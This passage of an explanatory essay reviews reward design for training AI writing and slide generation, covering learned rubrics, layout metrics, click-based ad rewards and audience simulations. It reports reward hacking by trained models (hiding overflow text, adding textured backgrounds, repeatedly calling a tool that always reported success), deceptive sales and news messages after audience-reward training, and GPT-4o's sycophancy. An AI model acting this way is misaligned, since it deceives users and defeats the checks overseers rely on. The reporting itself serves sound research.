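Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on such rubrics. A different judge, GPT-5.6, scored the trained model on a scale where the human texts get 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Writing a Wikipedia section | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Writing a section of a paper | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |

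The gain in stories is striking, but the final test used the same kind of rubric as the training. The experiment with papers shows why this matters. In that experiment, the team repeated the process, learning new rubrics against the policy it had just trained. After the first round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on. On the second set it scored 7.0, below the untrained model's 10.4, and on a third set both scored 8.4. All of the apparent progress was therefore specific to the first rubrics.

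A second round of training brought the score on the second set back to 10.4. It also raised the score on the third set, which the team never used for training, to 9.6. The table gives each model's lowest score on the three sets for papers, so the improvement for papers is more convincing than the improvement for stories, which had only one round of training and no test on unfamiliar rubrics.

The result was much weaker for Wikipedia, where the policy had to write a section from only a title and a heading. Li and colleagues think either the policy or the judge used in training was too weak. Both are plausible, since a small model may lack information about an obscure subject, and a judge without the facts can't reward accuracy. They also found that the judge matters even when the rubric is good. Given the learned rubrics for stories and Wikipedia, the untrained Qwen3.5 judge still scored AI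 text above the experts' text.

The researchers also compared the trained and untrained models' writing for themselves, without knowing which model had written which text. They preferred the trained model's story continuations 19 to 1 and its paper sections 16 to 2. The papers were their own publications, which they knew well. The untrained model crammed too much into each section of a paper, and its stories relied on weak similes, such as air that hung over a table "like a warm cloth."

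Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, even with so few comparisons. But the readers had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove, so they may have recognized the trained model's style or given those faults more weight than other readers would. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the claim that it approaches expert writing still depends entirely on the AI judge.

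### Is a better reward all that is missing?

Li and colleagues claim that ordinary reinforcement learning is "sufficient to train superhuman writing ability" and that it has failed so far because reward models don't recognize expert writing. If they are right, existing training algorithms would work for poems and presentations given a better way to score them.

The experiments support part of this claim. The Meta team used standard GRPO, and its readers strongly preferred the result. In *POLARIS*, plain GRPO did almost as well as the version with human stories. RcRL improved considerably when the judge compared stories instead of scoring them, with the same criteria and basic algorithm. In all three projects, a better reward led to stories that people preferred, at least over the untrained model's.

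The evidence doesn't show how much the *expert* part of the reward contributed, because the Meta team reports results for the untrained model and other companies' models, but not for the same Qwen3.5 model trained just as long on an ordinary rubric. Training on an ordinary rubric also improved the stories in *POLARIS*, so it might have produced part of the 19 to 1 result here.

The results aren't superhuman, either. The trained model scored below the human texts on stories, on Wikipedia and on the paper rubrics it hadn't trained on. Even a score above 10 wouldn't prove much, because GPT-5.6 reached 11.5 on the second set of paper rubrics without this training.

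The method may also have a built-in limit. It looks for criteria on which experts beat the model and stops when it finds no more. At that point, the judge rates the model's writing as highly as the experts', and the method offers no direction for further improvement. AlphaZero's reward, the result of the game, had no such limit.

Finally, the Meta team's judge scores one text at a time, so its reward does nothing to protect variety.

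### Quality or signs of human authorship?

The search for a rubric favors any rubric that scores human texts above a model's, whether it detects better writing or some other difference. The novels in the story experiment are old enough to be out of copyright, for example, so a rubric could favor old-fashioned phrasing. Some of that preference would be legitimate in this task, since the model has to continue the story in the author's style. But a rubric that mainly detects human authorship, as Xia and colleagues' first reward model for stories seems to have done, would be a poor guide to quality.

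The Meta team has some evidence that its rubrics measure more than whether a person or an AI wrote the text. It divided human papers into three groups by writing quality and compared each group with sections by GPT-5.6. The best-written papers outscored GPT-5.6's sections by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. A rubric that only detected human writing would have given all three groups about the same lead. However, an AI model assigned the papers to the groups, so the result may show only that two AI systems agree about what good writing is.

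The last column of the table describes a version of the model that the team trained with an additional reward for matching the human author's style. A program computed this reward from features such as sentence length and punctuation.

| | Human author | Before training | After training | With the additional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
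| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The untrained model wrote shorter sentences than the human authors, and training made its sentences much longer than theirs. It also went from using fewer semicolons than the authors to using many more. By the team's overall measure of these features, the trained model resembled the authors less than the untrained one did. The rubric can't have been detecting authorship through these features, or the score would have fallen. But the trained model seems to have exaggerated some marks of literary prose, as R1 did with its imagery. The judge did not penalize this, and gave the same 8.2 to the version with 27-word sentences and the version with 20-word sentences.

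Readers who had no part in designing the rubrics could settle much of this by comparing the trained model's stories with the prize-winning authors' own continuations and with stories by a model trained on an ordinary rubric. They should read passages longer than the 300 words used in this experiment, so that they notice habits that become tiresome with repetition.

Comparing clumsy stories by people with AI stories that experts admire would best show whether a rubric measures quality or detects human authorship. A rubric that measures quality should rank the AI stories higher, while one that detects human authorship would favor the clumsy ones. Suitable texts already exist, such as the AI passages that experts preferred to human ones in the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon.

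## How much of a presentation can a machine check?

A program can check more of a presentation than of a poem, because a slide deck has to meet many practical requirements that have little to do with taste. For example, the text has to fit on the slide and be readable from the back of the room. A deck also reports facts, which a reader can compare with their source. It's much harder to check whether the deck convinces its audience.

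| Layer | What can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The file opens and every slide displays | A program | Very little |
| Nothing overlaps or runs off the slide | A program that measures positions | Overlaps that the designer intended |
| The text is legible | A program that reads font sizes | The size of the room and screen |
| The facts match the source | An AI judge or a person with a checklist | Errors that aren't on the checklist |
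| The argument holds | Only someone's judgment | – |
| The deck suits its audience | Only someone's judgment | – |

### Measuring a layout

Language models often write slides in HTML, the code behind web pages. A browser turns the code into a picture, but the model that wrote it usually doesn't see the result. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, tried to correct the resulting layout faults with reinforcement learning. They wrote a program to measure each of four faults:

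- **Wrong shape:** A standard slide is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, a ratio of 16:9. The program opens the page at that width and measures how tall its contents are. If too much text stretches the page to 960 pixels, the ratio is only 4:3.
- **Empty space:** The program turns the slide gray and measures how much the brightness varies in a large rectangle around each pixel. Areas with almost no variation count as empty, except near the edges.
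- **Collisions:** The browser reports a rectangle for each element. The program looks for unrelated elements that overlap, elements that stick out of their containers, and elements that run off the slide.
- **Imbalance:** The program finds the visual center of all the elements and measures how far it is from the center of the slide.

The last measure uses this formula, where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances as shares of the slide's width and height:

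d = √((Δx / 0.05)² + (Δy / 0.15)²)

If the visual center is 10% of the width too far right, d is 2. If it's 10% of the height too low, d is only 0.67, because the team considers sideways imbalance more noticeable.

To test the measures, six annotators with experience in slide design labeled the faults in about 2,000 slides. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a method scores a faulty slide as worse than a sound one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

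| Fault | Slides affected | GPT-5.2 as judge | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shape | 56.0% | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Empty space | 46.5% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Collisions | 13.9% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Imbalance | 25.0% | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The programs beat GPT-5.2 on every fault. GPT-5.2 accepted the shape of nearly every slide, even when it was almost square.

The annotators looked for 21 kinds of fault. The team concentrated on layout because layout faults best predicted which of two slides the annotators preferred. But only two kinds of fault, irrelevant material and too little information, concerned content, and none covered false claims or weak arguments. The most common fault, an unsuitable or unattractive image, affected 80.8% of slides, and none of the four programs can detect it.

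### Training on the measurements

Pan and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that had already learned from many good slides. Given a request, background material and the earlier slides, the model wrote the next slide. It made eight attempts for each of 5,704 prompts, and the team used GRPO to compare their scores. Within each group of eight, the team put the four scores on a common scale, because otherwise the most variable score would have dominated the reward.

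The model soon began to score well without making better slides. It used a setting that hides whatever doesn't fit on the page, which gave overfull slides the right shape. It also added textured backgrounds, which the program counted as content. When the team added explicit penalties, the model stopped producing whole types of design, so the team changed the measurements instead. The program now removes the hiding setting and background images before measuring, and blurs fine texture.

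People experienced in slide design then rated the layouts without knowing which model had made them. GPT-5.2 also rated the slides, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | Slides within 5% of the right shape | Human rating | GPT-5.2's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 36% | 3.31 | 3.99 |
| Trained on GPT-5-mini's ratings of the slides | 45% | 3.35 | 4.03 |
| Trained on the four measurements | 85% | 3.56 | 4.06 |
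| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 3.44 | 4.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 3.08 | 4.15 |

Training on the measurements also reduced empty space by 44%, collisions by 43% and imbalance by 28%. The human rating rose by only a quarter of a point, so correcting these faults helped, but the layouts still lacked much of what people wanted. The lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is uncertain because it was statistically significant in only one of two tests.

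GPT-5.2 gave its own slides the highest rating in the table, while people gave them the lowest. Across individual slides, its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.22. AI ratings were also less useful for training, because GPT-5-mini gave all eight slides the same score in about 30% of groups, and the model learned nothing from those groups. With the measurements, this happened in 0.14% of groups.

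The measurements also have a serious weakness, which is that they can improve while the slides become more alike. When Pan and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, every layout measure improved. The share of slides with the right shape reached 95%, and empty space nearly disappeared. But the model had dropped all the designs it knew except a few safe templates. The reward scored each slide separately, so it couldn't penalize the model for repeating designs.

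### What training adds to imitation

Pan and colleagues trained their model on single slides. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), a report from Peking University and Alibaba, extends the approach to whole decks. Its reward averages five measures of the finished slides: shape, filled space, collisions, balance and font size.

The team first trained two Qwen3.6 models to imitate slide decks made by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning on the five measures. It tested them on PresentBench, whose style the practice tasks copied, and on the slide tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work. The table shows the total score on the five measures, out of 5, for one version of the training.

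| Model and test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, PresentBench | 3.81 | 4.14 | 4.20 |
| 35 billion parameters, PresentBench | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.36 |
| 27 billion parameters, GDPval slides | 3.26 | 3.35 | 3.37 |
| 35 billion parameters, GDPval slides | 3.34 | 3.44 | 3.75 |

On PresentBench, most of the improvement came from imitation, especially for the smaller model. Reinforcement learning helped the larger model more than the smaller one, mainly by preventing collisions.

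The report's figures show exceptions to the gains it describes as consistent across all five measures. On the GDPval slides, the smaller model's score for shape fell from 0.93 to 0.70 after imitation, and then to 0.58 after reinforcement learning that rewarded the right shape. The larger model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Evidently, the models had learned to control a slide's length on familiar kinds of task but could not do so reliably on others.

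Three annotators also compared decks made before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. They preferred the appearance of the later decks 77.1% of the time for the smaller model and 82.4% for the larger. For overall quality, the figures were 66.9% and 71.8%. The reward didn't cover content, so better appearance probably explains much of the overall preference.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, this team found that dropping the KL penalty didn't hurt results on PresentBench and usually raised the layout scores slightly. Those scores can't show whether the slides became less varied, because they also rose in the AeSlides experiment when the model collapsed into using templates.

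### Two slides for a hospital board

Suppose a radiology department asks its hospital's board to buy a second MRI scanner. One slide is titled "Key considerations" and has four equal boxes labeled "Efficiency," "Quality," "Innovation" and "Growth," each with an icon and a general sentence. Another slide is blank except for "11 weeks," the average wait for a scan, on the left. The speaker pauses before explaining what happened to one patient during those weeks.

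The five measures from the Alibaba report would score the slides roughly as follows.

| Measure | What earns full marks | "Key considerations" | "11 weeks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | A ratio of 16:9 | 1 | 1 |
| Filled space | Content in at least 70% of the central area; 20% or less earns 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Collisions | None; each one costs 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Balance | Similar amounts of content on the left and right, and at the top and bottom | 1 | 0 |
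| Font size | Text between 14 and 52 pixels | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.6 |

The first slide gets full marks, yet it leaves out how long patients wait, what the scanner costs and what the department wants. If a policy wrote both slides for the same request, their advantages would be +0.2 and −0.2, so training would make the vague slide more likely.

A slide with a single block of content always gets zero for balance, so moving "11 weeks" to the middle wouldn't help. The balance formula assigns each block to the half of the slide that contains its center, and a block centered exactly on the dividing line counts as being on the right.

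Pan and colleagues left covers, section dividers and closing pages out of their training data, partly because these follow different design principles. They made no such exception for deliberately sparse slides in the middle of a talk, but they did tell AI judges not to penalize "intentional minimalism." A person could apply that instruction by asking what a slide is for, but the formulas measure only what is on it.

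### Learning appearance from people's ratings

Developers can train a model on people's opinions of slides instead of writing formulas. In *Presenting a Paper is an Art* (2025), Liu, Yang and colleagues trained such a model, PresAesth, which takes images of slides as input. They altered slides from academic talks to make better and worse versions, and two or three annotators rated each version and labeled its faults. This produced 2,000 pairs, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing.

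PresAesth learned three tasks through GRPO: rating a slide from 1 to 10, naming its faults, and choosing the better of two versions. It picked the version that people preferred 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for GPT-5. This suggests that a model can learn to judge slides much better than general-purpose models do, although the deliberately altered versions in the test may be easier to compare than two competent designs.

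PresAesth was much weaker at the other tasks. Its ratings were off by 1.33 points on average. People rated most slides between 5 and 7, so a program that gave every slide a 6 would be within one point most of the time. PresAesth was hardly better than the general-purpose models at naming faults.

Liu and colleagues used PresAesth to guide revisions, not as a reward for training the model that wrote the slides. If a slide's rating is too low, PresAesth suggests changes, another program revises the layout, and the system keeps the best-rated version. In one test, the average rating rose from 3.2 to over 8 within three rounds. However, PresAesth supplied both the ratings and the advice, so the slides may have improved less than their ratings did.

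Revision can fail if the reviewer doesn't notice the faults. Pan and colleagues had a general-purpose model review GLM-4.7-Flash's slides, with up to ten rounds of revision. The reviewer approved about 70% of the slides after one round, despite obvious problems, and the average human rating fell from 3.31 to 3.11.

A scorer like PresAesth could reward qualities that the layout formulas leave out, such as harmonious colors. But a developer can correct a formula after seeing how a model exploits it, as Pan and colleagues did with the textured backgrounds, while a flaw in a neural network scorer is harder to find and remove. Pan and colleagues compared their formulas only with general-purpose AI judges, so it remains open whether a scorer trained on people's ratings of slides would make a better reward.

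### Checking the facts

When a deck summarizes a document, the document can serve as an answer key. The Alibaba report describes a system that lists each document's main figures, terms and likely misunderstandings, then writes a request that leaves out the answers and a checklist that tests for them. For example, the request might ask for a slide on waiting times, while the checklist requires the slide to give the wait as 11 weeks. Separate items test whether the deck covers the required material and whether it does so accurately. The team made 4,802 tasks with almost 210,000 checklist items, or about 44 per task.

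An AI judge still has to decide whether a deck satisfies each item, but checking whether a slide includes "11 weeks" is far easier than judging whether the slide is persuasive.

A presentation can be clear and well organized and still get many facts wrong, so the facts need a separate check. Before training, the smaller Qwen3.6 model scored 92% on PresentBench for content quality, which includes logical order and clear main points, but only 67% for the accuracy of its data, claims and citations.

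The team used its checklists to pick difficult tasks for reinforcement learning, but not as part of the reward. It left rewards for content to future work.

### Can a reader recover the request?

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, tried to reward a deck for conveying its purpose. A language model sees only the finished slides and guesses the original request. The closer the guess, the higher the *inverse specification reward*:

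reward = 0.40 × topic + 0.25 × audience + 0.15 × number of slides + 0.20 × themes

Each part is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the request was for eight slides for a hospital board about a second MRI scanner. If the model guesses the audience and number of slides correctly but gets half marks for topic and themes, the reward is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10, or 0.70.

This reward can detect vagueness that the layout measures miss, since nobody could guess from the "Key considerations" slide that the department wants a scanner. But a policy could also earn a high reward by copying the request onto the first slide ("A second MRI scanner: proposal for the hospital board") and leaving the rest of the deck as vague as before. The reward also compares topics mainly by their words, so a guess of "new imaging equipment" might earn nothing for topic even though it is close in meaning.

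The inverse reward made up a fifth of the total reward. The rest came from checks on structure and display, a content score, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings of appearance. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam used the total reward to train a small Qwen model to research a topic and build a deck with 14 software tools. They then scored the model on 48 business requests with the same reward system.

| | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.6 |
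|---|---|---|---|
| Decks completed | 34 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Inverse specification score | 0.412 | 0.530 | 0.616 |
| Total score | 0.544 | 0.724 | 0.794 |

The total score rose by 33%, but the trained model also finished more decks. The display quality scores match the completion rates almost exactly, which suggests that unfinished decks scored zero. If they scored zero on every measure, the average total for a finished deck was about 0.77 before training and 0.76 after, and the average inverse specification score fell from about 0.58 to 0.55. Training taught the model to finish more decks, but there's little sign that it made the finished decks better.

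These results come from the model after 200 training steps. By step 1,000, it had stopped making slides. It used all 35 of its turns to call a tool that reviews the deck, even though there was no deck. Every successful action earned a bonus of 0.01, and this tool always reported success.

The rest of each action's reward was the resulting change in the deck's quality. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam used this so that the model could learn which of its many actions had helped. That part is a potential-based reward, like the distance along the track in the boat-racing example. The flat bonus was not potential-based, so the model could collect it repeatedly without making progress, as the boat did with the green blocks. The average training reward kept rising as the model stopped making slides. The researchers also blame the failure on the lack of a KL penalty and on using only two attempts per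 group.

### Testing whole pieces of work

GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Patwardhan and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, and that performance was improving roughly linearly over time. That finding covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how close the models were to experts on slides, or on a deck's argument as opposed to its accuracy or appearance.

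OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks and an automated grader. The Alibaba team scored its results on the slide tasks with a different AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash. The smaller Qwen3.6 model's score rose from 74.5 to 79.4 after it imitated two models, the stronger of which scored 82.8. Gemini applied one criterion at a time, which probably makes its scores more dependable than GPT-5.2's overall ratings of slides. But they are still an AI model's judgments, and a hospital board might rank the same decks differently.

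## Can the audience's behavior serve as the score?

A computer can record an audience's actions as exactly as a win at chess, and nobody has to explain what makes the text good. For example, it can record whether a hospital board votes for a new scanner, or whether people click on an advertisement, buy a product or press the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer.

An exact count of what an audience does can still be a poor reward if it depends mostly on luck, or if the counted action isn't what the text was meant to achieve. Advertising is a good first test because its purpose is narrow and platforms record how people respond to millions of ads.

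### Learning from clicks

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text, and they can run up to five versions of an ad at once. The first models behind the tool learned by imitating sample rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, on records of past clicks.

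The reward came from the *click-through rate*, the share of views that lead to a click. This rate also depends on the picture, the kind of business and the people who see the ad. To isolate the effect of the words, the team used older ads for which advertisers had written several texts but changed nothing else, and kept only texts with at least 2,000 views. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate counted as preferred. This produced about 7 million pairs without paid raters. The team then trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry rule.

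On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks only about 57% of the time. Luck probably explains part of the error, because Facebook's click count, though exact, is a noisy measurement of the text. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and 2,000 people see each one. They will get 60 and 66 clicks on average, but the weaker text will come out ahead more than a quarter of the time.

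The team trained AdLlama against the reward model using PPO, with a KL penalty and a length penalty. The reward rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive, which the team attributes to overoptimization. The team chose which version to release using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human comparisons.

### What the Facebook trial showed

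In the live trial, which ran for ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Given the reported error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%.

The trial therefore shows that giving advertisers access to AdLlama instead of the imitation model increased clicks on their ads. It doesn't show that AdLlama wrote better ads than people do. The result covers every ad in the trial that aimed at an immediate response, even if the advertiser ignored the model's suggestions.

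Part of the gain may come from the number of variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads. Meta's delivery system favors the variations that perform best, so having more to choose from could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better.

Clicks are also a proxy. Jiang and colleagues say advertisers really want purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If one in 30 people who click goes on to buy, the 60 clicks in the example bring only two sales. A text that attracts curious people who never buy anything would still earn a high reward.

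AlphaZero learned from games it played itself, whereas all the clicks used to train AdLlama came from older ads that people had written. Readers' responses to AdLlama's own ads therefore could not correct the reward model during training. Jiang and colleagues suggest using those responses in later rounds, which would bring the method closer to learning from wins.

### Winning customers with false claims

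A seller can win a sale by describing a product well or by describing it falsely. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what models learn when the reward is success with an audience. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 people with different biographies, who each read two messages, commented on them and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate whichever of its own messages the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the results of the second method. GPT-4o checked each message against the original product description, biography or article.

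| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

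Deception increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone," which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

The effect of training on deception varied widely. In sales, training added only three or four misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's false posts nearly tripled, while Llama's became less common. The paper's abstract makes the pattern look neater than it is by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods.

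El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches again became more common on average, and so did populist rhetoric in campaign statements, but false claims in those statements did not. Training on an audience's choices therefore doesn't inevitably lead to deception, but the reward does nothing to discourage deception that the audience can't detect.

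Real people confirmed one part of the result by choosing the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the figure from the simulation. However, they only said which description made them more likely to buy and did not spend their own money. Real customers may also know things that expose a false claim, which El and Zou expect could reduce the problem.

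A chess player can't win by lying about where the pieces are, because both players see the whole board. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches. A real buyer would discover that a watch case was made of the wrong material when it arrived, after the seller had been rewarded for the sale. Penalizing the seller for returns would help in that case, but a voter or a reader of the news may never learn that a claim was false.

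### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

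The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

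The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had gone into the reward. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off." OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

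The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is told that a risky plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and regret the plan a month later, but the reward reflects only the thumbs-up.

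The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that training on preferences can penalize an accurate answer when it contradicts what the user believes. It adds that larger models flatter more because they are better at inferring what a user thinks.

Thumbs-up ratings have other faults besides a taste for flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in public use, describes models that predict whether a user will press thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Their scores agreed well with those of an ordinary reward model, but the developers still judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

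- Users rarely reward a clarifying question, even a useful one. They react to the final answer, so the predictor favors long answers over questions.
- Many users press thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night.
- Romantic role-play and image requests get different shares of positive ratings, so a predictor can score well by recognizing the type of request.
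- A user's mood may depend on earlier answers instead of the latest one.

The developers kept these predictors only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several specific behaviors over different periods of time. If the policy learns to exploit one of them, a developer can see which one and change its effect on the reward. Someone still has to decide which behaviors are good signs.

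### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, coauthor of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn from the consequences of their actions. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement," in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. An AI system trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton propose *grounded rewards*, which come from what happens after the action.

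Silver and Sutton give the example of a cake recipe. An expert can read it and predict that the cake will be good, or someone can eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. Both rewards come from people, but only the second is grounded. For a system that teaches languages, they suggest exam results as the reward. Their list of possible signals also includes sales, profit and likes.

This argument explains an advantage of AdLlama's reward. If an unfashionable phrase makes more people click, the click data will show it, whatever a marketing expert thinks. But a thumbs-up is also a grounded reward, since a real user gives it after reading an answer. A grounded reward is not limited by what an expert can foresee, but the developer can still choose the wrong consequence to reward.

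Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines several such signals to suit the user's goal, rather than a system that blindly pursues one. The user's feedback would correct the combination over time. Someone who wants to get fitter might receive a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then becomes the highest goal, which works if people report it after months of exercise, but if they report it after a few seconds, the system could learn to flatter them as GPT-4o did. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that correcting a reward by trial and error doesn't guarantee a perfect one.

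### Waiting for a poem to take effect

A poem affects people by being read, so a reader's choice between two poems is already partly based on their actual effects. A quick choice misses the later effects, such as whether the reader remembers the poem, returns to it or sees something differently because of it.

Those effects take time to appear. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had waited a week for readers' reactions, the run would have taken 200 years. For Dickinson's poems, the wait would have been even longer, because most of her readers came after her death. A developer could avoid the wait by training a reward model on which old poems have lasted, but their survival also depended on publishers, teachers and editors. The policy could also exploit that reward model like any other.

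Much of a poem's effect on people is also private. Someone who recites it at her father's funeral leaves no record that a developer could use. A website can measure how long a reader stays on the page, but a reader who leaves after four lines may have been bored or moved enough to stop. Asking the reader would settle which, but the reward would then depend on a rating again instead of on behavior.

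Finally, the same work affects readers differently, and a developer can't repeat a reading under the same conditions. AlphaZero could return to a position and try another move. A poem for a colleague's retirement has one reader who matters most, and she can't read 16 versions as if each were the first. Advertisers get around this by showing an ad to thousands of people, whose differences average out.

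Presentations often have a clearer result, such as the board's vote on the scanner, but each deck usually gets only one. If a better deck raises the chance of approval from 50% to 60%, a researcher using a standard statistical test would need about 390 meetings with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital's budget and the speaker's reputation may affect the vote far more than the slides do. Using the vote as the score would also reward a deck that exaggerates the waiting times, as long as nobody on the board checks them.

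### Can a product for everyone have taste?

Even if a company could measure readers' reactions perfectly, it would still have to decide whose reactions to count. In his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero argues that commercial AI will never have good taste because taste consists mainly of rejecting things. A chatbot that dismissed its users' favorite books would lose customers. Even great writers disagree about what to reject. Tolstoy found Shakespeare repulsive and tedious, and Virginia Woolf looked down on James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which Vladimir Nabokov considered the greatest prose masterpiece of its century.

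Romero thinks companies therefore build models that adapt to each user. He says a model that prefers spring with one user and autumn with another likes neither. He claims that the business rules out taste, not that the technology does.

His direct evidence is limited to a single conversation, in which he showed his essay to the AI model Fable 5.2. The model pointed out five flaws, then withdrew all five criticisms when he objected, which was the right response if his objections were good. Giving way in an argument about books is also different from writing without a consistent style. But a reward that pools everyone's approval could encourage both, because it favors whatever offends the fewest people.

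Companies don't have to use such a reward. One reader replied to Romero that he had in effect given the formula for AI with taste, which is to let it be opinionated. A developer could do this by basing the reward on the responses of a chosen readership, such as the editors and subscribers of a poetry magazine. The model would then get no extra reward for pleasing anyone else.

A large company would have enough readers to choose from. In April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that one default personality couldn't suit them all. If one user in a thousand cared about contemporary poetry, that would be 500,000 people. If each of them compared two poems, the company would have more than ten times as many pairs as Fein and colleagues used to train their model of readers' taste in stories.

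OpenAI responded by planning to let users choose from several personalities. This weakens Romero's claim that a mass product has to settle for one average taste. But letting users pick a personality they like is different from training on readers with demanding taste. If each user's ratings shaped a private version of the model, it could learn to flatter that user's taste. A model fitted to a chosen readership would have to be held to that readership's standards even when the user disagreed.

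It is unclear whether a company would pay for this. Astral Codex Ten guesses that OpenAI's experimental fiction model received few resources, because Altman mentioned it once and never again. Literary magazines survive on small readerships, but a developer would also have to keep collecting judgments of the model's work as it changed, to stop it from exploiting an outdated reward model.

The developer would also have to defend the choice of readers. One basis for it is Hume's joint verdict of good critics. But *Can Machines Learn Taste?* points out that Hume never claimed his critics were right in the way a math answer is right. The editors of two poetry magazines could train two different reward models, and counting their subscribers' reactions would not prove either model wrong.
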